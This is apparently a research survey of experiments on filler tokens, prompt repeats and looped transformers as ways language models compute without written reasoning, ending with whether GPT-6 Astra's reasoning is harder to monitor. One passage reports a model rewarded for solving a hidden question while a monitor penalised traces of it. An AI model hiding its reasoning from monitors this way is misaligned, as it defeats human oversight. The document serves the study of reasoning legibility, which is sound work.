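Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic result is the strangest. Filler lowered its accuracy by 21 points, while repeats raised it by 15. The model can evidently cope with counting, since it gained 6 to 7 points on the competition problems with a filler three times as long. Greenblatt does not explain the drop. The model may have stopped answering in the required form, so it is worth reading the responses before concluding that filler disturbs the calculation. When Baherwani and colleagues used animal names as filler on multiplication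 problems, Qwen3.5-397B wrote long texts instead of a number, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to zero. A mixture with only a quarter animal names was enough to cause this.

The type of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5's accuracy. On the competition problems, it scored 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. The length of the filler mattered more, but most of the gain came from short counts. Counting to 30 raised its arithmetic score from 46.8% to 56.5%, while counting to 100 gave 58.7% and counting to 1,000 gave 55.5%. GPT-4.1 never improved, and its score fell from 15.8% to 11.0% when it counted to 1,000. Repeating the problem many times did not lower Opus 4.5's accuracy in the same way. In a larger set of arithmetic runs, one extra copy of the problem raised its score from 46.2% to 55.1%, and both five and forty copies gave 59.9%.

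Some models had this ability before it was discovered. On the competition problems, Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, gained 2.7 points from repeats, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 5.2 points.

### Thirteen models and one filler

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues published a comparison of 13 models on 1,000 nested arithmetic problems and 1,000 four-digit multiplications. Every prompt had ten worked examples, and the filler counted from 1 to 100. These are the main rows:

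| Model | Arithmetic: baseline / filler | Change | Multiplication: baseline / filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% / 91.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% / 72.8% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% / 57.0% | +11.2 | 71.8% / 81.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% / 61.7% | +10.7 | 96.0% / 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% / 40.2% | +8.7 | 61.0% / 65.8% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% / 26.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% / 30.9% | −2.3 |
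| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% / 99.9% | +0.1 | 98.5% / 100.0% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% / 32.7% | −1.8 | 70.6% / 77.9% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% / 14.1% | +0.6 | 77.0% / 82.7% | +5.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% / 22.8% | −0.6 | 92.0% / 95.1% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% / 9.7% | −1.3 | 69.6% / 69.2% | −0.4 |

\* The API did not allow prefilling.

The evidence for Opus 4.5's 11-point gain on arithmetic is far stronger than the evidence for Opus 4.6's 30-point gain. Opus 4.5 could not include any reasoning because the answer was prefilled, and nearly all of its 1,000 responses count in both runs. The gain is about five standard errors even without a paired comparison. Greenblatt had also found a 12-point gain for the same model on separately generated problems of the same type.

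Opus 4.6's scores cover only the responses left after the researchers discarded those with reasoning. About 410 responses were left in the baseline run, of which some 253 were correct, and about 80 in the filler run, of which some 73 were correct. Nobody knows how many of the discarded problems the model would have solved without reasoning. Depending on whether it would have solved none or all of them, its accuracy over all 1,000 problems could be anywhere from 25% to 84% for the baseline and from 7% to 99% with filler. The baseline range lies within the filler range, so the data don't establish that filler helped. In another configuration, the model reasoned in 68% of its responses rather than 90%, and accuracy on the remaining responses was 81% rather than 91%, as one would expect if discarding removes mainly the hard problems.

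Opus 4.6's smaller gain on multiplication, 7.1 points, is better evidence. It is about 3.5 standard errors, and the margins of error imply that almost no responses were missing from either run. By contrast, GPT-5.2's 3-point gain on arithmetic is based on only about half of the filler responses.

None of the open-weight models clearly improved on nested arithmetic, but DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.5 all improved on multiplication. Low baselines do not fully explain the lack of gains on nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 started three points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 there, but its accuracy fell slightly with filler tokens, while Sonnet's rose by nearly nine points.

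A zero in this table also applies only to counting. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting here, but all 17 kinds of filler improved its accuracy on another task, where it had to count the variables in a short piece of code. Most other leading models were already too good at that task to show a gain.

### The same model on different tasks

DeepSeek V3 barely responded to filler in Greenblatt's tests, with a gain of 1.3 points on arithmetic that is well within chance. Brauer and colleagues, also in July 2026, found one of the largest gains on record for the same model family. They used five worked examples that contained the filler, and four tasks:

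| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Name a letter of a recalled word | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

A question of the first type asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93. The researchers kept only facts the model could reliably recall when asked directly, so its failures on this task come mostly from the combining step rather than from missing knowledge. The two columns of the last row are not comparable because the researchers gave Kimi K2 easier equations to raise its very low accuracy.

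Reporting only the most successful filler lengths slightly inflates the figures, but a gain of 30 points on 800 systems of equations is too large to be luck. The 3-point gain on two facts is close to what noise and choosing the best length could produce, so the main evidence for it is the paired test on counting filler.

The order of the filler affected accuracy on the task with one fact. DeepSeek V3 scored about 72% with dots, counting or the alphabet as filler, and about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. So filler that carries no information about the problem can still reduce accuracy.

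Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in writing, benefited too. With an empty thinking block, filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on equations. A larger, 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task but did not improve on addition, so size alone does not guarantee that filler helps.

### Small models and multiple-choice questions

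Jang and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that the smallest benefited most from filler, which seems to contradict Greenblatt's conclusion. They tried six kinds of filler, including spaces, line breaks and dashes, on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, and gave the models no worked examples. They counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a reply in the wrong format could not lower its score.

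These are their results with spaces as the filler:

| Model | Test | No filler | 64 spaces | 512 spaces | 2,048 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MMLU | 65.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | MMLU | 78.7% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | MMLU | 82.5% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | ARC | 78.6% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 25.7% |
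| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | ARC | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 36.8% |

The smallest model, SmolLM2, rose from 42.7% to 53.0% on ARC with 64 filler spaces, and its largest gain with any filler was 12.4 points. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, lost about three points on MMLU with 64 spaces. At 8,192 spaces, the three larger models scored between 17% and 26% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give.

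The 12.4-point gain is the largest among many combinations of filler, length and test, so it overstates what a tester would get from a filler chosen in advance, but it is still too large to be noise. SmolLM2 started not far above guessing, however, and a weak model can gain on multiple-choice questions just by losing a bias towards one letter. The scores don't show whether SmolLM2 improved this way or by working through the questions better. In Greenblatt's tests, where a model had to produce a number, the weakest models gained little or nothing. Both findings can be true, but a large gain on multiple choice is weaker evidence of extra calculation than a similar gain on numerical answers would be.

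Jang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, at different stages of its training. Early on, adding 64 line breaks lowered its ARC score. By late pretraining, the line breaks no longer lowered the score, and during the later training to follow instructions, the model consistently scored about one point higher with them, a difference of only a dozen questions. Seeing the same small gain at successive stages is slight evidence that it is real, though the stages belong to one training run and are not independent tests.

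### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeats of the problem contain the question, so they are not strictly filler. They help partly because the model has already seen all of the first copy when it reads the second. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the prompt in February and March 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used seven benchmarks, some of them in two versions. Of 70 tests, 47 showed a significant improvement with a second copy of the prompt, and none showed a significant decline. At their threshold of *p* < 0.1, chance alone would produce three or four significant results in each direction.

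Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve accuracy, so the improvement for those models came from the content of the second copy.

The gain was larger when the answer options came before the question, since the model first reads the options without knowing what to look for. The clearest case is a task the researchers designed to show this effect, which lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. The effect of reading order also helps explain why GPT-4o gained here but not from the repeats in Greenblatt's tests, where the problems were short and had no list to search.

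*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question in the prompt neither raised nor lowered accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks. This is expected if the benefit comes from processing the passage again after the question, because the passage appears only once in these prompts.

Repeating the prompt had much less effect when the models reasoned step by step. Leviathan and colleagues counted 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in total. They point out that written reasoning often starts by restating the question anyway.

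The results from Leviathan and colleagues are only partly comparable with those of the other studies. They asked the models not to reason, but Greenblatt thinks they did not test models answering without writing anything first. Some of their gains on mathematics may therefore come from replies in which the models wrote a few steps before answering.

### How the gains compare with written reasoning

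The most useful measure of a filler gain is the share of the distance to written reasoning that it covers. For Opus 4.5 on competition problems, all three scores are available. For the other tasks below, the calculation assumes that reasoning would reach 100%, which makes the share a minimum:

| Model and task | Baseline | Filler | Written reasoning | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% | 13% |
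| Opus 4.5, generated arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 100% at most | At least 22% |
| DeepSeek V3, equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 100% at most | At least 43% |
| DeepSeek V3, two facts | 21.1% | 24.1% | 100% at most | At least 4% |

Filler tokens come closest to matching written reasoning on short calculations that the model can already do some of the time. They provide much less of the benefit of written reasoning on the competition problems, which also require the model to find an approach. Greenblatt's data do not show whether filler tokens help with any part of those problems other than the arithmetic.

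Greenblatt also measured the benefit of repeats by how long problems would take a strong high-school student, as estimated by Opus 4.5. Repeats increased the length of problem that models able to use them could solve with 50% accuracy by a factor of about 1.3, for example from three minutes to about four. In the best models, filler worked about as well as repeats.

Filler tokens can fail to improve accuracy for several unrelated reasons. GPT-4.1 seems unable to use them, Qwen3.5-397B had a baseline multiplication accuracy of zero when given no worked examples, and GPT-5.5 has almost no errors left to correct. Reporting all three as "no effect" hides these differences. Most drops in accuracy come from very long filler or from filler that disrupts the answer's format, but Gemini 3 Pro's drop on arithmetic remains unexplained.

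There is little evidence on the newest models. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, up to GPT-5.5, without reasoning tokens on 43 benchmarks, including ones for code, knowledge and tool use. These benchmarks would be good for testing filler outside arithmetic. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 appear to be the most recent models with published filler results, and the only convincing gain in either model's results is Opus 4.6's 7 points on multiplication. Testers cannot turn reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they cannot measure the no-reasoning baseline that the test needs.

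## Finding out why filler tokens helped

A model may score higher with filler tokens because it worked on the question at the extra positions, or because the filler changed something else, such as how often it replies in the required format. The higher score alone does not show which happened. If the model worked on the question at the filler positions, it can reason without writing the reasoning down, whereas a change in reply format would only mean that the baseline was badly set up.

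### Five explanations of a gain

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model works on the question at the filler positions | Intermediate results are present there, and replacing them changes the answer | Read and replace the internal vectors, or stop the filler from reading the question |
| The prompt reads differently | Announcing filler helps even if none follows | Announce filler and leave it out, or add filler without announcing it |
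| Attention or positions shift | The gain survives when the filler can't read the question | Stop the filler from reading the question, or imitate the shift without filler |
| The answer format changes | The new correct answers replace wordy or malformed replies | Read the replies, or compare only the permitted answers |
| Chance | The gain shrinks on new problems | Choose the filler on one set of problems and test it on another |

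More than one of these can be true, even for the same model.

Putting the filler before the question is an easy way to prevent the model from processing the question at the filler positions. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor DeepSeek V3 clearly gained from filler placed there, which is evidence against a general benefit from a longer prompt. The result is less informative about effects that require the filler to come right before the answer.

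Chance is a plausible explanation for a gain when a tester tries many fillers and reports the best. Suppose 17 kinds of filler have no effect, and each measured difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. The best of the 17 will still appear to add about 2.7 points on average.

### Wording and answer format

Greenblatt's announcement-only run showed that, for Opus 4.5 on competition problems, the gain reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* came from the tokens and not from the way the prompt described them. Greenblatt also pointed out that problem repeats and different kinds of filler give similar gains, although they should suggest different things to the model. Baherwani and colleagues, who repeated the word "pause" as filler, found that mentioning the filler in the prompt made little difference on other tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% on multiplication when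 the prompt mentioned the filler and 80.8% when it didn't. On nested arithmetic, it scored 52.5% and 51.7%.

Filler can still change how a model follows its instructions. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the model to reply "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product met a condition, such as being odd. Qwen3-235B never replied "N/A" when it answered at once. When it wrote out a count first, it replied "N/A" for 98.8% of the odd products, but its accuracy on the other products fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. A product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model needed only their last digits to apply the rule. The filler therefore more likely made the model apply a rule it had been ignoring than perform the hidden computation that Baherwani and colleagues infer.

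Without filler, Opus 4.5 applied the rule to 33.5% of odd products. With filler, it applied the rule to 44.5% and multiplied equally well. Both explanations fit these results.

The clearest format effects come from Qwen3.5-397B. With ten worked examples, 14 of 17 fillers lowered its multiplication accuracy, nine of them by more than 75 points. Repeating "pause" lowered accuracy by 79 points, while dots raised it by 1.4. As with animal names, the model probably stopped giving a short answer, since the word "pause" is very unlikely to destroy its ability to multiply.

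Filler can also raise scores by making a correctly formatted answer more likely. Worked examples teach the format too, which may partly explain why the best filler for Qwen3-235B depended on how many examples the prompt contained. The ranking of fillers of equal length reversed, which would not happen if only the amount of extra room mattered. With about 100 filler tokens, 16 of the 17 kinds helped when the prompt had two examples, but only nine helped when it had twenty, where the average gain was 0.1 points.

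### Where the answer position looks

Researchers need access to a model's internal vectors to test whether it works on the question at the filler positions, so these experiments use open-weight models. Brauer and colleagues first examined attention. At each layer, the answer position divides its attention among all the tokens available to it, in shares that add up to 100%. The researchers totaled the shares for each part of the prompt, using 100 questions per condition, such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93".

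In DeepSeek V3, the system prompt and the worked examples took 70% to 90% of the attention with or without filler. The rest changed considerably. These are the shares at layer 40, where attention to the question peaked without filler:

| What the answer position reads | No filler | 10 dots | 100 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 15.8% | 3–4% | 3–4% |
| The filler | – | 13% | 18% |

The filler positions in turn put 5% to 12% of their attention on the question in the middle layers, and later dots put about 20% of theirs on earlier dots. A route through the filler had thus replaced most of the direct route from the question to the answer.

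Attention shares show where a position could get information but not what it received. Any added tokens take some share, even if they contribute nothing. Single examples are even weaker evidence. Jang and colleagues show a question about the creatine kinase reaction that Gemma 3 answered correctly only with 16 spaces as filler. At layer 23 of 34, the spaces put strong attention on the correct option, D. But the researchers picked a question where filler had corrected the answer, and across all of MMLU the same 16 spaces lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.5 points.

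### One sum through the layers

Brauer and colleagues used the second method, the logit lens, to follow the systems of equations. It converts the vector at each layer and position into the token that vector is closest to producing. For sums of two recalled facts, they kept only the number tokens and checked whether the most probable one was a value they were looking for.

One of their questions asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, which is 74 + 6 = 80. The table shows where each value was easiest to read in DeepSeek V3 with ten dots. The percentages cover all 244 questions of this type that the model answered correctly:

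| Value | Place | Readable in |
|---|---|---|
| First number (here 74) | The label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number (here 6) | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (here 80) | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

In a typical correct case, 74 appears right after the question, 6 appears a few positions later, and 80 appears just before the model writes it, in a layer close to the last. The first number is clearest at the label that introduces the dots, which is also an extra position between the question and the answer. Without filler, the sum was still readable at the answer position when the model answered correctly, but the two numbers were faint and did not appear one after the other.

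When the model gave a wrong answer despite the filler, the filler positions usually still held the two atomic numbers but not their sum. The researchers added up the readings over all these positions and ranked the number tokens. The correct sum was among the top two in 21.7% of correct cases and 2.0% of wrong ones. Both atomic numbers were in the top two in 34.0% of correct cases and 55.4% of wrong ones. Part of this increase occurs because the sum no longer takes one of the two places. The absence of the sum is not very surprising, because a model about to write a different number is unlikely to hold the correct one. The presence of both atomic numbers is more informative, because it means that the model had recalled both facts and failed at the addition. On questions about the letters in a capital city's name, the city was harder to find in wrong cases, which suggests that the model sometimes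 failed to recall it.

Researchers who look for a value they already know can easily find it by accident. Brauer and colleagues therefore also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each question, without the question or the answer, and asked which two numbers the model had been using. Claude's first two guesses were both right in 82% of the cases DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly. They were never both right when the list came from a different question. Claude relied heavily on fragments of element names in the list, and its success rate fell to 36% when it saw only the numbers.

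The readings also held up when the researchers ran the model at its original numerical precision instead of a compressed 4-bit version, and when they used a different kind of lens. But any such lens shows only what resembles a token, so it can't detect a calculation that the model carries out in another form.

### Moving filler from one question to another

A value can be readable at a position without affecting the answer. To test whether the model uses it, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the stored keys and values of the filler from one question to another:

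1. Take two questions with the same number to add but different facts. One could ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the other for Kierkegaard's plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135).
2. Run the model on both and save the KV cache. Kierkegaard's question is the donor and Mozart's is the target.
3. In the target's cache, replace the keys and values at the filler positions, in every layer, with the donor's. Leave the question as it is.
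4. Let the model produce the next token, and see how highly it ranks the donor's answer, 135, among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

With 100 dots and 500 pairs of questions, the exchange moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11. The donor's answer reached rank 1, meaning the model gave it, in about 13% of all pairs and in 22% of pairs where the model had originally got the donor's question right and the target's wrong. The two prompts contain the same dots, so the exchange would have made almost no difference if dots affected every question in the same way.

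At the answer position, the model can still attend to the target's own question, which may be why most swaps were incomplete. The model uses information about the question carried in the filler, but that is not the only source of its answer.

Other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Pairs | Rank of the donor's answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, 100 dots | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
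| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, only the first differs, 50 dots | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |

The equations matter because without them the filler might only hold words copied from the question, such as the name "Kierkegaard". The paired questions in this test ended in the same arithmetic but depended on different calculated values. The exchange changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, usually to one that was wrong for both questions.

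The two-fact test shows that the location of a value also matters. The logit lens had found the first atomic number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Replacing only those 12 moved the donor's answer up by 65 ranks, compared with 70 for replacing all 53. Replacing the other 41 moved it by 12 ranks and never changed the output to the donor's answer. If the transplant had only disturbed the model, replacing the 41 positions should have had the larger effect.

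### A gain from filler that cannot read the question

Baherwani and colleagues ran a different test on Qwen3-235B, blocking attention from the filler to everything before it so that the filler positions could attend only to each other. The answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler.

On four-digit multiplication without worked examples, the model scored 57.3% with no filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. With the filler blocked, it scored 60.7%, so almost all of the gain remained.

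That gain can't come from calculations about the question at the filler positions. To help calculate 4,821 × 7,306, a filler position would need at least some of those digits, and the block removes every path for them to reach it. The vectors at the filler positions are therefore effectively the same for every problem. They can't hold a partial product, though they can still add the same thing to each answer or draw attention away from other tokens.

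A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems is not much to build on, but a second series of runs, with a lower baseline, showed a larger one:

| What the filler can't read | No filler | Filler, nothing blocked | Filler, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before it | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| The other filler tokens | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| The system prompt | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |

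Filler tokens still helped under every block. The paper takes the 2.7-point drop in the third row as a sign that the filler tokens build on each other. But the four scores in the column with nothing blocked all come from the same setting and range from 47.2% to 50.8%, so a drop of that size could be noise.

The result also held when ten worked examples were included. Adding random numbers as filler raised accuracy from 63.9% to 67.0%, and accuracy was 67.5% when the filler couldn't attend to the question.

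The same model behaved differently when it had to count the variables in a piece of code. A probe that read the average vector over the filler positions at layer 75 predicted the correct answer 70% of the time with animal names as filler, 55% with Fibonacci numbers, which helped the model less, and 56% with no filler. Chance was 20%. The animal-name positions therefore contained some information about the answer, though the probe does not show that the model used it.

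The researchers also copied the vectors of the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers as filler. Copying them at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. In the earliest layers, this is close to swapping the words themselves, so high recovery there is expected under any explanation. From layer 70 on, the copy no longer helped, which suggests that the filler had already had its effect by then. Both runs used the same question, so the test can't distinguish information about that question from a general effect of animal names.

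### A shift that is the same for every question

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* offers one account of how filler could help without any information about the question. Suppose filler tokens take a share *s* of the attention at some position. The weights on all other tokens then shrink by the factor 1 − *s*. Because the filler tokens are identical, their values are nearly identical too, and the output of attention becomes

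$$\mathbf{o}_{\text{new}} = (1 - s)\,\mathbf{o}_{\text{old}} + s\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is the average value of the filler tokens. The filler scales down the old output and adds a nearly constant vector. According to the paper, this leaves fewer of the numbers inside the first layer close to zero. Digits and mathematical operators have more near-zero numbers than other tokens do, so the shift might strengthen the representation of the tokens that matter most in mathematics. The paper found the regular pattern only in the first layer.

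To test the idea, the researchers removed the filler and moved some of the near-zero numbers away from zero directly. If the shift is what helps, this should work as well:

| Model, MATH-500 | Unchanged | With filler | With the shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

Both rows show changes in the predicted direction, but with 500 problems each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The filler results are also the best of several lengths. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slashes gave the 75.0% in the table, while the best string of question marks gave 69.6%, below the unchanged model. The artificial shift has two settings, and accuracy rose only for certain combinations of them. Chance and selection could therefore explain much of the improvement in the table, though most of the seven models tested showed small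 gains.

A constant shift of some kind could explain the gain in Qwen3-235B that remained with the block in place. It explains the Opus 4.5 results poorly, because filler before the question should also shift attention but did not clearly help that model.

### Why both papers can be right

The transplants show that DeepSeek V3 uses information about the question from the filler positions. The blocked runs show that Qwen3-235B can improve on multiplication even when those positions have no such information. These results come from different models and tasks, and filler may help in different ways. Even within Qwen3-235B, the model seems more likely to be using filler to work on the question in the code task than in multiplication.

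The gains also differ in size. A constant shift could plausibly add the 3 to 9 points seen in multiplication, but it is less likely to explain why DeepSeek V3's accuracy on equations almost doubled, especially since five worked examples had already fixed the answer format.

Still, neither team ran the other's test. A transplant shows that the answer depends on the filler, but not that this dependence causes the gain. Once the dots receive most of the attention that used to go to the question, the answer would depend on them even if accuracy had stayed the same. The missing experiment is to block attention from DeepSeek V3's filler to the question and run the equations again. If the model does the extra work at the dots, accuracy should fall from 61% to near the baseline of 31%. For Qwen3-235B, transplanting filler between multiplication problems should have almost no effect if the constant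 shift explains the whole gain.

A tester who can run an open-weight model should start with the block, because it tests the gain directly. The logit lens and the transplant can then show what the filler positions contain and whether the model uses it. With a closed model, the tester can use only the controls on the prompt and the replies, which can rule out wording and format as causes of the gain but can't show what happens at the filler positions.

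### Attempts to train the ability

If extra positions are useful working space, a model should learn to use them better with training. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to do this and failed in two ways.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on responses in which Opus 4.5 wrote filler and then an answer. They varied the kind of filler, whether Qwen3-235B was trained on the filler or only on the answer, and whether the data included all problems or only those that Opus had solved. Qwen3-235B's accuracy improved, but it improved just as much without filler. The filler was the same for every problem, so the training data contained nothing about what Opus had calculated at the filler positions.

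In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own filler and received a reward for each correct answer. Only the answer tokens counted directly in training, but the updates could also change what the model computed at the filler positions. On multiplication, the model soon settled on colours, fruits and NATO alphabet words as filler. After 114 steps, its accuracy without filler or worked examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%.

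The benefit of filler disappeared after training. In a test with 10,000 responses per condition, the trained model scored 73.2% with no filler, 73.6% when the researchers supplied random numbers and 73.3% when it wrote the numbers itself. Neither gain is as large as its standard error. NATO words, which had added 2.9 points before training, lowered the score by 1.7 points afterward. A model's preference for some filler during training is therefore not evidence that the filler helps.

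In another experiment, researchers rewarded the model for answering a second question, while a monitor penalised any sign of that question in its reasoning about the first. The model got 96.5% of the second questions right, but only 94.4% when the researchers deleted its reasoning about the first. Replacing the deleted reasoning with a single random token recovered the lost accuracy, so accuracy depended on having something in that position, not on the content of the reasoning.

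These failures fit the evidence that Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication does not come from work on the question. They are weaker evidence about what training could achieve, because Qwen3-235B had only the correct answers and rows of filler to learn from, whereas the small models that Pfau and colleagues trained on 3SUM needed written calculations.

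## Judging a newer model that writes less reasoning

A newer model often scores higher than its predecessor with fewer reasoning tokens. It may make fewer mistakes to correct, do more of the reasoning within each forward pass, use a shorter notation, or run at a lower effort setting. Its written reasoning is as complete as before if it only makes fewer mistakes, but if it no longer writes down steps that the answer depends on, the token count understates how much reasoning it did.

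The most disputed case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, because of a press report that its design lets it do more computation before writing each token.

### How the shorter text would look

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of a model looking for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. It tries 5 and 5, sees that the product is 25, and then finds 3 and 7. The table extends this example with invented text:

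| | Reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Older model | Try 5 and 5. The sum is 10 but the product is 25. Try 4 and 6. The sum is 10 but the product is 24. Try 3 and 7. The sum is 10 and the product is 21. |
| Newer model, fewer mistakes | Try 3 and 7. The sum is 10 and the product is 21. |
| Newer model, terser notation | 5·5=25 no, 4·6=24 no, 3·7=21 yes |
| Newer model, more work per forward pass | None |
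| Newer model, lower effort | Try 3 and 7. The product is 21. |

Fewer mistakes and more work per forward pass are overlapping explanations. A model that starts with 3 and 7 either got lucky or ruled out the other pairs in its layers. The difference that matters to a reader is that the second row still contains the steps needed to check the answer and the fourth doesn't.

There is a little evidence that Astra uses terser notation. According to Bolddata's *GPT-6 Astra: More Efficient Reasoning, Harder to Audit?*, ARC Prize saw the model write compact symbolic notes about the rules, state and plans in its puzzle games. Such shorthand can be precise. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning process during training. If so, OpenAI doesn't directly reward the model for reasoning in full sentences.

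### Tests that tell the explanations apart

The effort setting is the easiest explanation to check. A tester can run both models at every level and compare their token counts at equal scores.

To separate the other three, a tester can use two kinds of problem. Puzzles with many possible approaches leave room for false starts. A long calculation with only one route, such as the repeated squaring described earlier, leaves almost none. These are invented results:

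| | Reasoning tokens per puzzle | Reasoning tokens per 30-step calculation | Longest calculation solved without reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 6,000 | 900 | 3 steps |
| Newer model, fewer mistakes | 2,000 | 900 | 3 steps |
| Newer model, terser notation | 3,000 | 450 | 3 steps |
| Newer model, more work per forward pass | 3,000 | 450 | 6 steps |

The older model writes 30 tokens for each step of a 30-step calculation. A newer model that only makes fewer mistakes saves no tokens here, because the older model made few mistakes. A newer model with terser notation writes 15 tokens per step, for a total of 450. One that does two steps per forward pass writes down only every other result, at 30 tokens each, which also totals 450. Token counts for long calculations therefore can't distinguish terser notation from doing two steps per forward pass, so the tester needs the final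 column.

That column is hard to fill in for Astra, whose lowest effort setting is "low". The tester can still give it short calculations and keep only the responses with zero reasoning tokens. This selection usually favours easy questions, but the bias is smaller here because generated calculations of the same length are about equally hard. The result may still be too low, since a model that could do six steps silently may write them down anyway.

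Anyone with the full reasoning text can check more directly by counting the intermediate results in it. The count falls if the model does more work per forward pass, but not if it only uses terser notation. Only OpenAI can do this for Astra, because users see at most a summary of the reasoning.

### Recurrent depth

The obvious way to let a model do more in one forward pass is to give it more layers. Recurrent depth, also known as looping, runs the same layers more than once instead. Raschka explains it using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026 with 22 layers that it runs twice:

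```
Ordinary model:
  text so far -> layers 1-22 -> next token

Looped model:
  text so far -> layers 1-22 -> layers 1-22 again -> next token

Either model, with a chain of thought:
  text so far -> layers -> "3" -> text so far + "3" -> layers -> "9"
```

In the cafeteria problem, a looped model could subtract 20 from 23 in the first run and add 6 in the second, so the "3" would never appear in the text. An ordinary model with 44 layers could do the same. Looping mainly saves memory, because the model gets the depth of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22. The second run takes about as much computation as 22 extra layers would, and it needs its own keys and values in the KV cache. Nanbeige's developers found that a third run improved the model slightly, but not enough to be worthwhile.

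Other models loop more. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, or 192 layer runs per token. A research model from 2025 has two layers at the start, four that repeat and two at the end, and the user chooses the number of loops. With 64 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layer runs. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of an everyday scene, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, but its results on GSM8K's math word problems and a programming test continued to improve with more. In another 2025 experiment that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics.

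Looping carries more information from one step to the next than a chain of thought does. A written token holds at most about 17 bits, while a loop passes on the whole vector at every position. A loop also lets the model use its early layers again, which helps when they hold a fact that the model needs only after working out something else. By then, an ordinary model has already passed those layers and has to write a token before it can use them again.

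But most of these designs use only a few loops, while a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. Reusing layers also does not in itself stop a model from writing out a chain of thought, as Raschka pointed out when the report about Astra appeared.

### What was reported about Astra, and what OpenAI has said

*The Information* reported on September 1, 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim. The article suggested that the technique could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

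OpenAI has neither denied this nor published the design. Pachocki, its chief scientist, replied only that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to that reply. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would amount to an admission that Astra loops. Six days later, Raschka still called the story unconfirmed but thought it highly likely. In December, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

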